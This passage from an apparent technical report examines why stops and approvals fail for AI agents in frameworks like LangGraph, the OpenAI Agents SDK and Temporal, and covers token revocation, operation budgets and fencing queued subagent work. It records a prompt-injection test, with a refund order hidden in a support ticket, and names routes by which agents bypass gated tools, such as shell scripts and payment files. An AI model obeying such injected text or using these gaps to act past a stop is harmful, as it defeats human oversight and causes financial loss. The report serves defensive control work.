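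These results suggest a simple fix, which is to run the payment after the approval rather than in parallel with it. But the developer doesn't always decide which actions run in parallel. In OpenAI's SDK, the model can request several tools in one response, and requiring approval for one tool doesn't pause the others. Each tool that can do serious harm therefore needs its own approval requirement.

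Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has only three options. If nothing delays the second branch's effect until the decision, the effect leaks. If the scheduler delays it, branches with effects no longer run in parallel. The third option is a separate component that must approve each action just before it takes effect. A framework could include such a component, but none of those Khan tested did.

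LangGraph can cancel a running branch, but not through an interrupt. In the forum thread *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a user named gui asked how to abort a parallel branch once a safety check fails. A reply recommended raising an ordinary exception, which makes the scheduler cancel every branch still running. This is cruder than a pause, and it comes too late to prevent actions a branch has already taken.

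### How an action outlives a cancelled run

In Python, cancelling an asynchronous task raises an exception inside it the next time it waits for something. Asynchronous tools wait often, so they stop quickly. But many tools are ordinary blocking code, which frameworks run on a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the same program. The exception does not reach that thread, so a payment tool, for example, can still send a payment after the framework has reported the run as cancelled.

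JavaScript has the problem even with asynchronous code. Its standard abort signal only notifies running code, which may not respond. Khan found that in LangGraph.js, the JavaScript edition, an action still took effect after the framework acknowledged an abort. Whether a cancel button works can therefore depend on how a developer wrote one tool, which the person pressing the button cannot see.

A timeout can fail in the same way, and automatic retries can make the result worse. According to LangChain's changelog, LangGraph 1.2.0 introduced time limits for individual steps, but only for asynchronous Python ones. When the limit expires, LangGraph discards the state changes from that attempt and applies its retry policy. This does not cancel a payment request that the step has already sent, so a retry could send a second one.

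A stop can also fail if an approval request is still open. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a case in which someone stops a run while a request is on the screen, and a late click on "Allow" then runs the step. Having the stop withdraw every open request prevents this. The same work recommends testing a stop at each phase of a run and repeating the test with an open request thirty times. Thirty attempts have about a 4 percent chance of missing a failure that occurs one time in ten, but about a 74 percent chance of missing one that occurs one time in a hundred.

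### Results by framework

Khan replaced the model with a script in these tests, so that the results would depend only on the framework.

| Framework | Approval pause and rejection | Resuming | Cancelling | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Fails | Fails | Works for asynchronous tools, fails for worker threads | Fails |
| LangGraph.js | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Fails | Works | Fails for worker threads; asynchronous tools not tested | Works |
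| Microsoft Agent Framework | Fails | Works | Works for asynchronous tools, fails for worker threads | Fails |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Fails | Works | Works for asynchronous tools, fails for worker threads | Works for asynchronous tools, refuses synchronous ones |
| CrewAI | No approval before an action | Not tested | Fails | Reports the timeout only after the action has landed |

The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan imposed a deadline from the surrounding program. CrewAI collects human feedback after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test.

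The successes show that the failures are avoidable. LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI save completed work and reuse it when a run resumes. OpenAI's SDK rejects timeouts on synchronous tools, which is better than accepting a time limit it can't enforce. But these results apply only to the set-ups that Khan tried. A LlamaIndex user separately reported a handler that ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out.

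### Approvals that repeat an action

The failure on resuming happens because LangGraph restarts an interrupted step from the beginning. If a step writes a ledger entry and then asks a clerk for approval, it writes a second entry once the clerk approves. In all 1,000 random workflows, the approval step ran again on resuming. LangChain's *Durable execution* advises developers to wrap side effects in tasks so that LangGraph can look up the saved results instead of repeating the work. In the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer whose team kept seeing duplicate log lines complains that the workaround requires splitting steps in two.

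Running in parallel also makes this worse, because one approval could lead to a supplier being paid twice. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, August 2026) tested what happens when several processes pick up the same approval at once, as they might if a clerk's click reaches two servers. In LangGraph 1.2.9, the approved action generally ran once for each process that resumed it. This happened every time in 36 of 40 test conditions, and two processes on separate machines duplicated the action in all ten trials.

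After crashes in the August tests, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded as complete, and CrewAI repeated completed actions even though its documentation rules this out. LlamaIndex had a clean result in July for a step that had already finished, but it warns developers that code before a wait may run again within the same step.

### How often models produce the dangerous plan

A framework that can leak an action will do so only if actions start in parallel. Khan gave models ten office-style tasks, 100 times each, and counted how often they requested a consequential action in the same response as a harmless lookup. Khan then ran the three tasks most likely to trigger such paired requests through a real LangGraph workflow, 100 times each, for four of the models.

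| Model | Runs with the parallel plan, ten tasks | Leaks in 300 live runs, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not run |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0 |

The 1,200 live runs produced 215 leaks. Every time a model produced the plan, the action took effect during the pause. The percentages exclude runs in which the model never requested the consequential action. DeepSeek's two figures come from different versions.

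The 215 leaks depend on Khan's workflow design, which put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another, as in the invoice example. If the developer had put the action after the approval, the same plan would probably have run only the lookup early, since none of the 363 downstream effects leaked. The 215 leaks show what happens when a company relies on a pause to stop neighboring branches, but they don't indicate how often approvals fail in ordinary use.

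Models also behave more cautiously on realistic tasks. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on the retail and airline episodes of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The models usually gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 responses that requested a change also contained a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of the 52 responses where it requested any, while Claude never did.

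Whether a model makes calls in parallel seems to depend as much on the task as on the model. When Khan gave GPT-4o five operations that each called for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Office work has many pairs like this, including paying a supplier and emailing a confirmation. In τ-bench's reference solutions, 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two changes. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one may make parallel calls more or less often, so a company should not count on a model making one call at a time as a safeguard.

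An attacker can also get a model to produce this plan. Khan hid an instruction in a support ticket telling the model to issue a refund, and tried it 100 times on each of four models. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups 95 times, Llama 19 times, Claude 7 times and Gemini never. All 121 refunds went through during the approval pause.

There is less evidence from real deployments. In a search of public bug trackers, Khan found 13 direct reports of related failures: six about repeated work, five about parallel approvals and two about cancelling. None involved an action that took effect while someone was still deciding whether to approve it. Such failures may be rare, or people may not notice them, since a clerk who rejects a payment has little reason to check whether it had already gone out.

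### What durable execution fixes

Khan ran equivalent tests on Temporal, the durable-execution engine that people most often name as a replacement for an agent framework. A durable-execution engine logs each completed step so that a workflow can continue after a crash.

Temporal prevented the repeated actions. Khan shut down a worker after it completed an action, then made a new worker replay the entire history. The new worker read the saved result from the log, and the action happened only once.

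The other problems remained. When one branch waited for approval, a parallel branch still completed its action, and a later rejection could not prevent it. This does not contradict Temporal's documentation, so it is a design choice. Cancelling works only if the running activity regularly sends a heartbeat, a short message to the server, because the activity receives the cancellation through heartbeats. A blocking activity without heartbeats completed its action after the caller had received the cancellation, while the same activity with heartbeats stopped. An activity that overran its deadline also still took effect.

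A company building a new system benefits from durable execution, particularly for payments that must not repeat. It still has to put approvals before the actions they govern and add heartbeats to long-running tools.

### What the frameworks have changed since

LangGraph's maintainers have acknowledged part of the problem. One of them opened an issue reporting that steps with two pending approvals ran again after a person answered only one, and the team fixed several related bugs in January 2026. Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records a larger change on 5 November, when version 1.2.20 gave each approval request its own identifier and added a strict mode that refuses outdated answers.

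These changes should make it harder to apply an answer to the wrong request. The release notes do not mention whether strict mode also rejects two answers that arrive at the same moment, the case that failed in Khan's August tests. None of the LangGraph changes listed between 3 and 20 November makes parallel branches wait for an approval. Khan's live runs used version 1.2.7, so a company on a newer version should repeat the tests.

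LangChain, the company's higher-level library, can now raise a separate approval request for each tool call that needs one. The company recommends this setting for new agents and plans to make it the default in the next major release. LangGraph also now has a graceful shutdown, which lets the current superstep finish and then saves the run so it can resume. This suits maintenance, but in an emergency every action in that superstep would still take place.

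OpenAI's SDK has a new setting that limits how many local tools run at once, according to NewReleases. Setting it to one would prevent overlap, but an unapproved action could still run before a person decides whether to approve another.

Eino, a framework from the CloudWeGo project, makes the choice of when to stop more explicit. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes three ways to cancel: immediately, after the model's current response, or after the current tool calls finish. If the agent takes too long to reach a safe point, the cancel becomes immediate. The caller can also tell if the agent finished before the cancel took effect, which a plain "cancelled" message would not show.

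### SoundGate, a gate outside the framework

Khan's own repair, SoundGate, is a tool gateway that remembers its decisions. A short wrapper around each tool asks SoundGate for permission before the tool acts. The request identifies the run, gives a key that names the action, and states whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
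2. If SoundGate has already released this action in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

Rule 4 now makes the parallel payment wait, and rule 1 refuses requests from a worker thread that outlives its run. SoundGate also refuses approvals for a cancelled run, so a late click on "Allow" has no effect. Lookups do not pass through the gate, so they continue while a payment waits.

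The duplicate check depends on how the key is chosen. A key built from the supplier and invoice number stays the same when a step runs again, so SoundGate detects the repeat. If the harness creates a new key on each attempt, SoundGate treats the repeat as a new payment. If a developer uses one key for two different invoices, SoundGate refuses the second, and a supplier goes unpaid until someone notices. Keys apply only within a run, so if a clerk restarts the whole job as a new run, the ledger or payment system needs its own check for invoices the company has already paid.

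SoundGate cannot recall an action after releasing it. Some payments have two stages, an authorization that reserves the money and a capture that takes it, and each needs its own permission. Rejecting the capture leaves the money reserved.

In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked every failure found in the six frameworks. With the gate in place, the 1,200 live runs produced no leaks, and the 400 runs with the hostile ticket produced no refunds. The wrapper took 22 lines of Python, or 42 of JavaScript, and required no changes to the frameworks.

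On 20 τ-bench episodes, SoundGate added a small delay, a median of 1.1 milliseconds per change, and released all 20 legitimate changes submitted to it. Saving each decision to disk so that it survives a restart takes around 7 to 11 milliseconds, which adds less than 3 percent for a subagent that makes a call every 400 milliseconds. With eight clients, SoundGate saved 715 decisions a second on a workstation, far more than the 20 a second that the company's subagents would need if every call went through it.

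Khan also used formal verification, which proves properties of a program mathematically instead of testing examples. The proofs cover a model of the decision rules and hold for any number of runs and actions. Khan proved, for example, that the rules never release a rejected action or release the same action twice. A separate search of nearly 75 million states, which allowed requests to arrive in any order, found no violations. To check that the real program matched the model, Khan ran both through 12 million random operations and found no differences. Khan also used another tool to check how the program's threads could interleave.

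This work found two bugs that ordinary testing had missed, one of which would have let SoundGate release a held action twice. But the verified part is small. It excludes the operating system, the network code, the optional replication across several servers, and the wrappers that a company writes for itself.

### How an action could miss the gate

All of SoundGate's guarantees rest on complete mediation, and at an ordinary company several kinds of action might not reach the gate.

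The simplest failure is a tool that nobody put behind a stop check. A developer might add a refund tool, test that refunds work, and forget to add the check. Connecting an agent to an outside server can add many unchecked tools at once. LangChain's adapter for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect tools to models, makes every tool on a server's list available to the agent. If the server's operator later adds a tool that sends messages, the agent may get it without anyone at the company reviewing it.

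Shell access is a larger gap. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) describes agents that can run commands. Such an agent could bypass the wrapped payment tool and pay with a short script, if it can reach the payment service and find a usable credential.

File writes can trigger payments, which is easy to overlook. Many accounting systems pay suppliers by picking up a file from a shared folder. The agent's harness does not classify writing that file as a payment, and blocking network access does not prevent it. Models can also request tools that do not exist, as Llama did in 117 of 1,000 runs. A harness that passes unknown tool names to a catch-all handler could carry out such a request outside the gate.

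Khan wrote a program that searches code for unwrapped tools, but it cannot check third-party libraries or calls that the searched code assembles while running. A stronger method uses the operating system to block every network destination except the gate. When Khan ran all five Python frameworks this way, calls from unwrapped tools failed with an error, so a missing wrapper becomes obvious the first time someone uses the tool. Further restrictions on the tool's process can limit which folders it writes to and block other local channels. These methods work only on Linux, so a company that runs agents on other systems would need equivalents.

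Blocking everything except the gate also cuts the tool off from the bank. Some program on the gate's side then has to forward the released payment, and Khan's proofs do not cover it. But this program can also hold the only credential that the payment service accepts, so that a script, a forgotten tool or a second harness cannot make payments itself. A company can check this in a test environment by removing the wrapper from the payment tool and confirming that the payment fails.

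## How much can a fast agent do before the stop takes effect?

Even a well-placed stop takes time to work. A person or a monitor has to notice the trouble, someone or something has to decide to act, and the refusal has to reach every service that might accept another call. During that time, the accounts-payable subagents keep making 20 tool calls a second.

### Process safety time

Process engineers begin with the process safety time, which is the interval between the start of a fault and the harm that follows if the safety function does not act. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), takes this definition from IEC 61508 and adds that the safety system should respond fast enough even under worst-case conditions.

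If a tank would burst 60 seconds after its controller fails, its process safety time is 60 seconds. Some of that passes before the pressure reaches the trip threshold, and the sensor, logic unit and valve must respond in the time that remains. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a magazine for refinery engineers, gives typical response times of 5 to 40 seconds for a temperature sensor in a protective sleeve and one to two seconds per inch of valve size for a hydraulic shutdown valve. Engineers therefore include a time limit in the safety function. IEC 61511-2 (2003), guidance on the safety standard for process plants, gives the example of closing a valve within 5 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar.

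A common rule of thumb is that the response should take less than half the time between the trip point and the harm. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, explains that the margin allows for equipment that slows down with age, as when valves foul and stick, and argues that engineers should base it on how much slowing they expect. A revocation service can also slow down if the agent floods it with requests, so a company should measure how long its stop takes under heavy load.

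The time taken to detect a problem, decide to stop the agent and propagate the stop must fit within the process safety time, even when a person makes the decision. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the operator's response to an alarm as part of the safety function when a site relies on that response. If a company's revocation message takes two seconds to arrive but a clerk needs four minutes to decide to send it, the stop takes more than four minutes.

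Pressure in the tank rises for a while before anything breaks, which gives some warning. But a command that deletes a production database can do all its harm in one call, so its process safety time is close to zero and no stop that reacts afterwards will be quick enough. The company has to block such a call beforehand, by requiring approval or removing the access. Where harm builds up over many calls, as with mistaken payments, the company can work out how much time it has to stop the agent.

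### From delay to loss

A rough estimate needs two multiplications:

calls before the stop = call rate × (detection + decision + propagation)

loss = calls before the stop × average harm per call

Suppose all eight subagents start paying credit notes as if they were invoices. One call in 40 is a wrong payment, averaging $800, and the money leaves at once. The average harm is then $20 per call, and the company loses $400 a second. If it can tolerate a loss of $5,000, its process safety time is 12.5 seconds.

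Suppose a monitor needs 60 seconds to notice the problem, a clerk needs four minutes to decide, and revocation takes two seconds to reach every service. In those 302 seconds, the subagents make 6,040 calls and lose about $120,800. Halving the revocation time would save 20 calls, while halving the clerk's time would save 2,400. The company would gain little from faster revocation until it sped up the earlier steps. But if it waited for 15-minute tokens to expire instead of revoking them, the total would rise to as many as 24,000 calls and $480,000.

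The company can also lengthen the process safety time. If the release program held every queued payment for at least 30 minutes, the clerk would have 30 minutes to stop the first bad one. This would probably protect payments more than any improvement in revocation, but it wouldn't help with emails, which are sent immediately.

The call rate in the formula should be the highest rate the services will accept, since a malfunctioning agent may work faster than usual. For example, a loop that retries failed calls without pausing could push the rate far above 20 calls a second.

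### Four ways to withdraw a permission

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) looks at the last part of the delay, which starts when the issuer revokes a permission. A token is in effect a copy of a permission, made when the issuer created the token. The issuer can change its own records immediately, but the copies stay in circulation. Chip designers have a similar problem when several processors keep copies of the same piece of memory and one of them changes it. Parakhin adapts their solutions to tokens and, for each one, derives a limit on the number of calls an agent can make after revocation.

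The issuer can send a message as soon as it revokes the permission. The agent keeps working until the message arrives, so if it makes *v* calls a second and the message takes *d* seconds to arrive, the agent can make up to *v* × *d* more calls.

With check on use, a program checks with the issuer whether the token is still valid. In Parakhin's version, it relies on each answer for *c* seconds before checking again. In the worst case, the revocation comes just after a check, and the agent continues for the whole interval plus the time *d* that the next answer takes to arrive, making up to *v* × (*c* + *d*) calls. Checking before every call removes *c* but delays each call.

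Time-based expiry stops an agent without a stop message. The issuer gives each token a lifetime of *L* seconds and refuses to renew it after revocation. If an agent making *v* calls per second renewed its token just before revocation, it can still make *v* × *L* calls.

A token can be set to expire after a number of operations. The issuer makes each token valid for *n* calls, after which the agent must request another. If the agent has used *k* calls when the revocation comes, it has *n* − *k* left, so it can make at most *n* more calls before the issuer refuses a new token. An agent that works twice as fast reaches this refusal in half the time, after the same number of calls. The other three limits all multiply the agent's speed by a length of time. This one doesn't, so neither the agent's speed nor the network's delay affects it.

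The limit works only if the agent cannot change the count, so the counter should be in a tool gateway or the receiving service, not in the harness.

Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten calls a second should not hold tokens limited only by time. Each subagent in the example makes only 2.5 calls a second, but the eight together make 20, twice the threshold. Since one revocation has to stop them all, the company should apply the rule to the group.

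### Parakhin's three simulations

Parakhin, a senior data engineer at the identity provider Okta, tested the limits in simulations. Simulated time passes in ticks, which could stand for 10 milliseconds or any other interval. Parakhin ran each strategy ten times in each of three scenarios and counted the unauthorized operations after revocation.

| Strategy | Limit | Customer records | Banking | Anomaly |
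|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | *v* × *d* | 500 | 14.9 | 108 |
| Check on use | *v* × (*c* + *d*) | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Expiry by time | *v* × *L* | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Operation budget | *n* | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

In the customer-records scenario, one agent made 100 calls per tick, and the issuer revoked its permission at the start. A push took 5 ticks, tokens lasted 60 ticks, and the budget was 50 calls. The results match the formulas exactly because the agent's speed never changed and the simulator followed the same rules. Parakhin gave check on use a network delay of only one tick. With the same 5-tick delay as push, check on use would have allowed 2,800 calls instead of 2,400.

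The budget's 120-fold advantage over expiry by time also depends on the chosen settings. A token lasting half a tick would have allowed 50 calls, the same as the budget. But if the agent worked ten times faster, this token would have allowed 500 calls, while the budget would still have allowed 50.

The agents in the banking scenario were slower, each acting on about half of the ticks. An attacker took over a payment agent that had passed authority down a three-level chain. Push allowed about 15 unauthorized operations, while the other strategies allowed 30 to 35. Results varied most under the budget, with a standard deviation of 13, because agents at different levels ran out at different times. Slow agents also take a long time to use up a budget, so the last agent to stop worked for an average of 37 ticks after revocation, compared with 10 under push. Expiry by time looked better than its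 worst case because the tokens had only 20 of their 120 ticks left at revocation.

In the anomaly scenario, agents suddenly sped up to 12 calls per tick, and a falling trust score triggered the revocation automatically. Check on use did best because the next check came within about two ticks, while a push took ten. Expiry by time never stopped an agent, since tokens lasted 3,000 ticks and each run lasted 300. Parakhin reports that the budget allowed 184 times fewer operations than expiry, but most of that gap comes from the long token lifetime.

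No strategy performed best in all three scenarios, so a company cannot choose one from the table without measuring its own delays and call rates. The main argument for a budget is the derivation, which holds for any speed. The simulations involved at most ten agents and no attacker who chose calls to do the most damage.

### The accounts-payable company after revocation

The table below shows the most calls that could still succeed after the administrator revokes the eight subagents' authority, at the ordinary rate of 20 calls a second and at ten times that rate.

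| Method | Ordinary rate | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute tokens, left to expire | 18,000 | 180,000 |
| Push that arrives in two seconds | 40 | 400 |
| The same push, but it misses one subagent | 2,285 | 22,850 |
| Budget of 50 calls for each subagent | 400 | 400 |

If the subagents renew their tokens at different times, expiry would allow about half of the 18,000 calls on average. Push is by far the best at the ordinary rate, provided the message arrives. A single subagent that misses it can make 2,250 calls before its token expires. The budget needs no message, so its limit of 400 holds even if the push never arrives.

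The company can combine the two methods. The push would usually stop the subagents within 40 calls, and if it missed one, the budget would limit the total to 85. The tokens should also expire after a set time. A subagent that makes 2.5 calls a second uses up 50 calls in 20 seconds, but one that makes a call an hour could hold a working token for two days.

Parakhin's limit applies to each capability, meaning each separate permission an agent holds, so an agent with several capabilities can make more calls. The figure of 400 assumes that a single budget covers everything a subagent does. If each subagent had separate tokens for the ledger, the mail server and the payment queue, each good for 50 calls, the eight together could make 1,200 calls. Eighty subagents with one budget each could make 4,000. If subagents can start further subagents with fresh budgets, the total number of calls has no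 fixed limit, so the issuer should deduct each new budget from the delegating agent's budget.

Some effects fall outside this count. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may already have been used to create another token, or to start a job that no longer checks the original. Revoking the original token does not necessarily invalidate the new token or stop the job.

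### What the budget should count

An operation budget limits the number of calls but not the damage they do. Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could spend its remaining calls on the most harmful actions available. At the average harm of $20 per call, the 400 calls would cost the company $8,000. If each were an $800 payment, they would cost $320,000. An agent that can choose the payment amount could do as much harm in one call.

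For payments, the company would do better to budget money. If the eight subagents together could pay out no more than $5,000 before renewing, they could make at most $5,000 in new payments after revocation, however many calls they made. The limit has to apply to a running total. Okta's *Identity governance for AI agents* describes a procurement agent that can approve invoices up to $10,000 for the user it represents, with a check each time. That check prevents one very large payment, but on its own it would allow 50 invoices of $9,000, or $450,000.

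A shared total is harder to enforce than a limit on each invoice. Suppose $1,000 remains and two subagents each try to pay $800. If each checks the balance before either has paid, both payments go through. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a remedy in which the system reserves part of the limit for an operation before carrying it out, so other agents cannot use that part. If a payment request times out, the company should keep the reservation until it knows the outcome, and a retry has to reuse the original key, as with SoundGate.

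Money is a convenient unit for a limit because the amount appears in the tool call. The harm from an email depends on its contents and recipient, so a simple counter cannot measure it. For actions that nobody can reverse, the company can set a low limit on the number of actions, such as five emails to new addresses. The limit for deletions might be zero, so that a person has to approve each one. For confidential data, it makes more sense to count the records an agent reads than its calls, because one call can return thousands of records. Parakhin notes that an agent that has read 50 records still has their contents after revocation.

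A budget, whether counted in calls or money, will not limit the loss before revocation if the issuer renews it automatically. In the 302 seconds of the earlier example, each subagent would use up its 50 calls and receive another 50 about 15 times, because nobody had yet told the issuer to refuse. The company can add a daily limit on total payouts that only a person can raise. If it usually pays out $150,000 a day and sets the limit at $200,000, a fault that goes unnoticed all day cannot cost more than $200,000. An unusually busy day will also stop the agents, though, and someone then has to decide whether to raise the limit.

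### What frequent renewal costs

A smaller budget gives a tighter limit but requires more renewals. Parakhin estimates the extra work as the time for one renewal divided by the number of calls in the budget. If a renewal takes one tick, the extra work is 2 percent with a budget of 50 and 10 percent with a budget of 10. With a budget below five calls, the extra work is nearly as great as with push, so the budget loses its advantage.

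For the accounts-payable company, a budget of 50 means 1,440 renewals an hour across the eight subagents, compared with 32 for 15-minute tokens. Each subagent would renew every 20 seconds, so if a renewal took 100 milliseconds, the subagent would lose only half a percent of its time.

Outages of the identity provider are a bigger concern, and they also affect tokens kept alive by a regular heartbeat. During a one-minute outage, 15-minute tokens with staggered renewals would usually leave at most one subagent unable to continue. With a budget of 50 calls, all eight would stop within 20 seconds. Staff who see many of these spurious stops may ask for a larger budget. A subagent could instead renew early, when it has ten calls left, which gives it four seconds to get a new token. If it keeps the ten unused calls, the limit for each subagent rises from 50 calls to 60.

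*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares checking every token with the issuer to using five-minute tokens and finds that both add delay. It describes the delay from issuer checks as acceptable in most cases. But in a design that lets a company revoke any branch of a delegation tree, the delay grows with the tree's depth. A check that takes 20 milliseconds per level would add 60 milliseconds to a call three levels down.

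### Tokens that outlive a disabled agent

Okta advertises a kill switch that can "shut down a rogue agent the moment you need to." In June 2026, Okta's support page described a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, then the application linked to it, and then the authorization server that issues the agent's tokens. After that, the agent cannot get new tokens, but its existing tokens keep working until they expire, unless the administrator also revokes them.

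If an administrator at the accounts-payable company followed only these three steps, the subagents could still make up to 18,000 calls. Shorter tokens would help, but at that time Okta did not allow lifetimes below five minutes, which is enough time for 6,000 calls. If each step takes 20 seconds, the subagents also make 1,200 calls before the administrator finishes. Disabling the authorization server may also cut off other programs that get their tokens from it.

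The support page is now partly out of date because Okta has changed what happens to agents that reach their tools through its Agent Gateway. According to Okta's help page in December 2026, deactivating such an agent also blocks requests it makes with unexpired tokens. In November, Okta (2026) had added a log entry for each request the gateway refuses for this reason.

Releasebot's *Okta Identity Engine Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces a 2 December announcement that calls the feature Runtime Kill Switch and says the gateway stops accepting requests "usually within seconds." If that takes five seconds, the accounts-payable subagents could make 100 more calls. Okta released the feature first to its preview environments, where customers try out new versions, so a company should check whether its production system has it yet. The block covers only calls that go through the gateway. If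 a subagent can call the ledger directly, the older warning about unexpired tokens still applies to that route.

The same question arises with other identity providers. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities* explains how to set up policies that stop agents from getting new access tokens. A company that relies on such a policy also needs to know how long existing tokens keep working. It can find out by disabling a test agent just after it receives a token, letting it keep making harmless calls, and counting how many succeed.

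## What happens to subagents and queued work when the parent agent is stopped?

In the accounts-payable example, cancelling the orchestrator's run or revoking its token leaves the eight subagents and the payment queue running. To stop them, the company has to find everything the orchestrator started or queued.

### What can outlive the parent

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can keep, pass on or use an agent's authority. Many carriers survive the agent that created them.

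| Carrier | Example at the company | Why it can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent | One of the eight, halfway through its invoices | It runs as a separate process |
| Derived token | A ledger token that a subagent got in exchange for a broader one | The issuer may not record which token came from which |
| Queue entry | A payment instruction awaiting release | The release program has its own credentials |
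| Scheduled job | A weekly reminder to suppliers that the orchestrator set up | The scheduler starts it without the orchestrator |
| Callback | A message from an outside service that triggers the next step | The outside service doesn't know about the stop |
| Reservation | Money that a payment provider has set aside but not yet taken | Another program may be able to complete the payment |
| Half-finished provider operation | A batch of transfers that the bank is working through | The bank needs nothing more from the agent |

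Scheduled jobs are easy to forget, and they create new work even after the parent agent is stopped. Deleting today's reminders from the mail queue achieves little if the job adds more next Monday.

### Cancelling is only a request

Cancelling everything the parent started may not stop all of it. Agents often start work through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) or through Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent hand a task to another, possibly at a different company. Both protocols have a cancel message, but neither guarantees that the work will stop.

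Under the draft Model Context Protocol rules for ordinary tool calls, a server that receives a cancellation should stop the work, but it may ignore the message if it cannot cancel that request. The harness should ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled the call. If a payment goes through despite the cancellation, the harness may discard the confirmation.

Longer jobs can run as tasks, which the harness starts with one call and checks on later. Model Context Protocol (2026) moved tasks into a separate extension in its 28 July revision. The extension's specification, *Tasks*, calls cancellation "cooperative." The server must acknowledge a cancellation request but "is not obligated to actually stop the work," and the task may still finish normally afterwards.

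Killing the orchestrator's process also affects tasks and ordinary calls differently. Over a web connection, the server must treat a disconnection during an ordinary call as cancelling it. But once the server has replied with a task ID, the call is no longer open, so the task continues unless someone sends a separate cancel request with that ID. The July revision removed the method for listing tasks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts both protocols. IDs held only in the orchestrator's memory are therefore lost with it and can't be retrieved by listing the tasks. The specification advises clients to save task IDs to durable storage, though it lets them delete their records as soon as they send a cancellation. A company that wants to check whether a stop worked should keep the IDs until every task has ended.

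A2A does let a client list the tasks it has given to a remote agent, but its cancel operation is no stronger. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states that the server will try to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed." Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), a guide to the version the project froze in March, explains that the protocol treats the remote agent as opaque, so the caller sees a task's state and output but not the agent's tools, memory or plan. If a supplier's agent reports a task as cancelled, the company cannot see whether that agent had already passed the work to another agent.

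A lack of updates is also weak evidence that a remote agent has stopped working. Google Cloud's *Method* page for its version of the A2A cancel call says only that the caller should expect no more updates if the agent supports cancelling. Callbacks can also continue after the parent stops, because A2A lets a remote agent send updates to a web address at the company until the task completes or someone deletes the callback. If the company's server starts the next step whenever an update arrives, it can restart a workflow that the clerk thought was over. The server should therefore refuse updates for stopped tasks.

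A protocol could hardly guarantee more than cooperative cancellation, because a bank that has sent a transfer may have no way to recall it. Zhu and Wang therefore accept cooperative cancellation and enforce the block at the service that carries out the action.

### Fencing the payment queue

Zhu and Wang's protocol traces carriers back to the original grant of authority, which they call the root. Suppose the finance director authorizes the orchestrator to pay this month's invoices, and a ledger of grants records this as version 7. Every token, subagent and payment instruction that derives from the grant carries that version number. A stop then has five steps:

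1. An administrator retires version 7. From then on, nobody can issue a token or delegate work under it.
2. The company looks up which carriers rely on version 7.
3. Each receiving service installs a fence that refuses any further action under version 7.
4. The company accounts for messages that were in transit between services when the administrator retired the grant.
5. A separate program checks the services' reports and returns a verdict.

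The first step alone doesn't block any payments, because subagents that already have tokens can keep using them until the fences are in place. Each service may install its fence at a slightly different moment. But each service processes its fence and incoming requests one at a time, so every request falls either before or after the fence, and nobody has to compare clocks across machines. The service must produce a receipt for each request it accepted before the fence.

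A fence has to sit at the last point where a service checks authority. The company's present design last checks authority at the entrance to the payment queue, so a fence there would not stop payments already in the queue. The protocol could still report a successful stop, because it would count those payments as accepted before the fence. To stop them, the company has to make the release program check the version number just before it sends each payment, and install a second fence at that check.

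With that change in place, suppose 40 payment instructions are outstanding when the administrator retires version 7. Of these, 31 are in the queue and 9 are still on the message bus.

- Of the 9 on the bus, 6 reach the queue before its fence is up. The fence refuses the other 3.
- The release program sends 4 payments before its own fence is up.
- It refuses the remaining 33 (31 + 6 − 4).

Four payments go out, and the company knows what happened to all 40. Without the check in the release program, 37 would have gone out.

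The 9 instructions on the bus show why the fourth step is needed. If the company only checked each program for remaining work, it could miss them, because the subagents could correctly report having sent everything and the queue could correctly report having handled everything it received. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message a unique ID and match it to one outcome: a service accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired. Comparing totals would not be enough, since one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

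The checking program returns one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every fence is in place, and the records account for all earlier work under the grant | The company has matched all 40 instructions to an outcome |
| Not quiescent | The records show work that is still open or that nobody has accounted for | A scheduled payment job is still active |
| Indeterminate | The records show no such work, but some evidence is missing or contradictory | The mail server has not confirmed its fence |

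A missing report does not count as a success, however long the company waits. "Quiescent" is also a weaker status than "stopped", because subagents may still be running or working under other grants. It also does not reverse the four payments that already went out.

### What the 17 cases show

Zhu and Wang built a single-computer version of the protocol and tested it in 17 cases. In the main comparison, a separate worker process scheduled an action, received a cancellation, acknowledged it and then attempted the action anyway. They kept this order of events fixed and changed only the controls.

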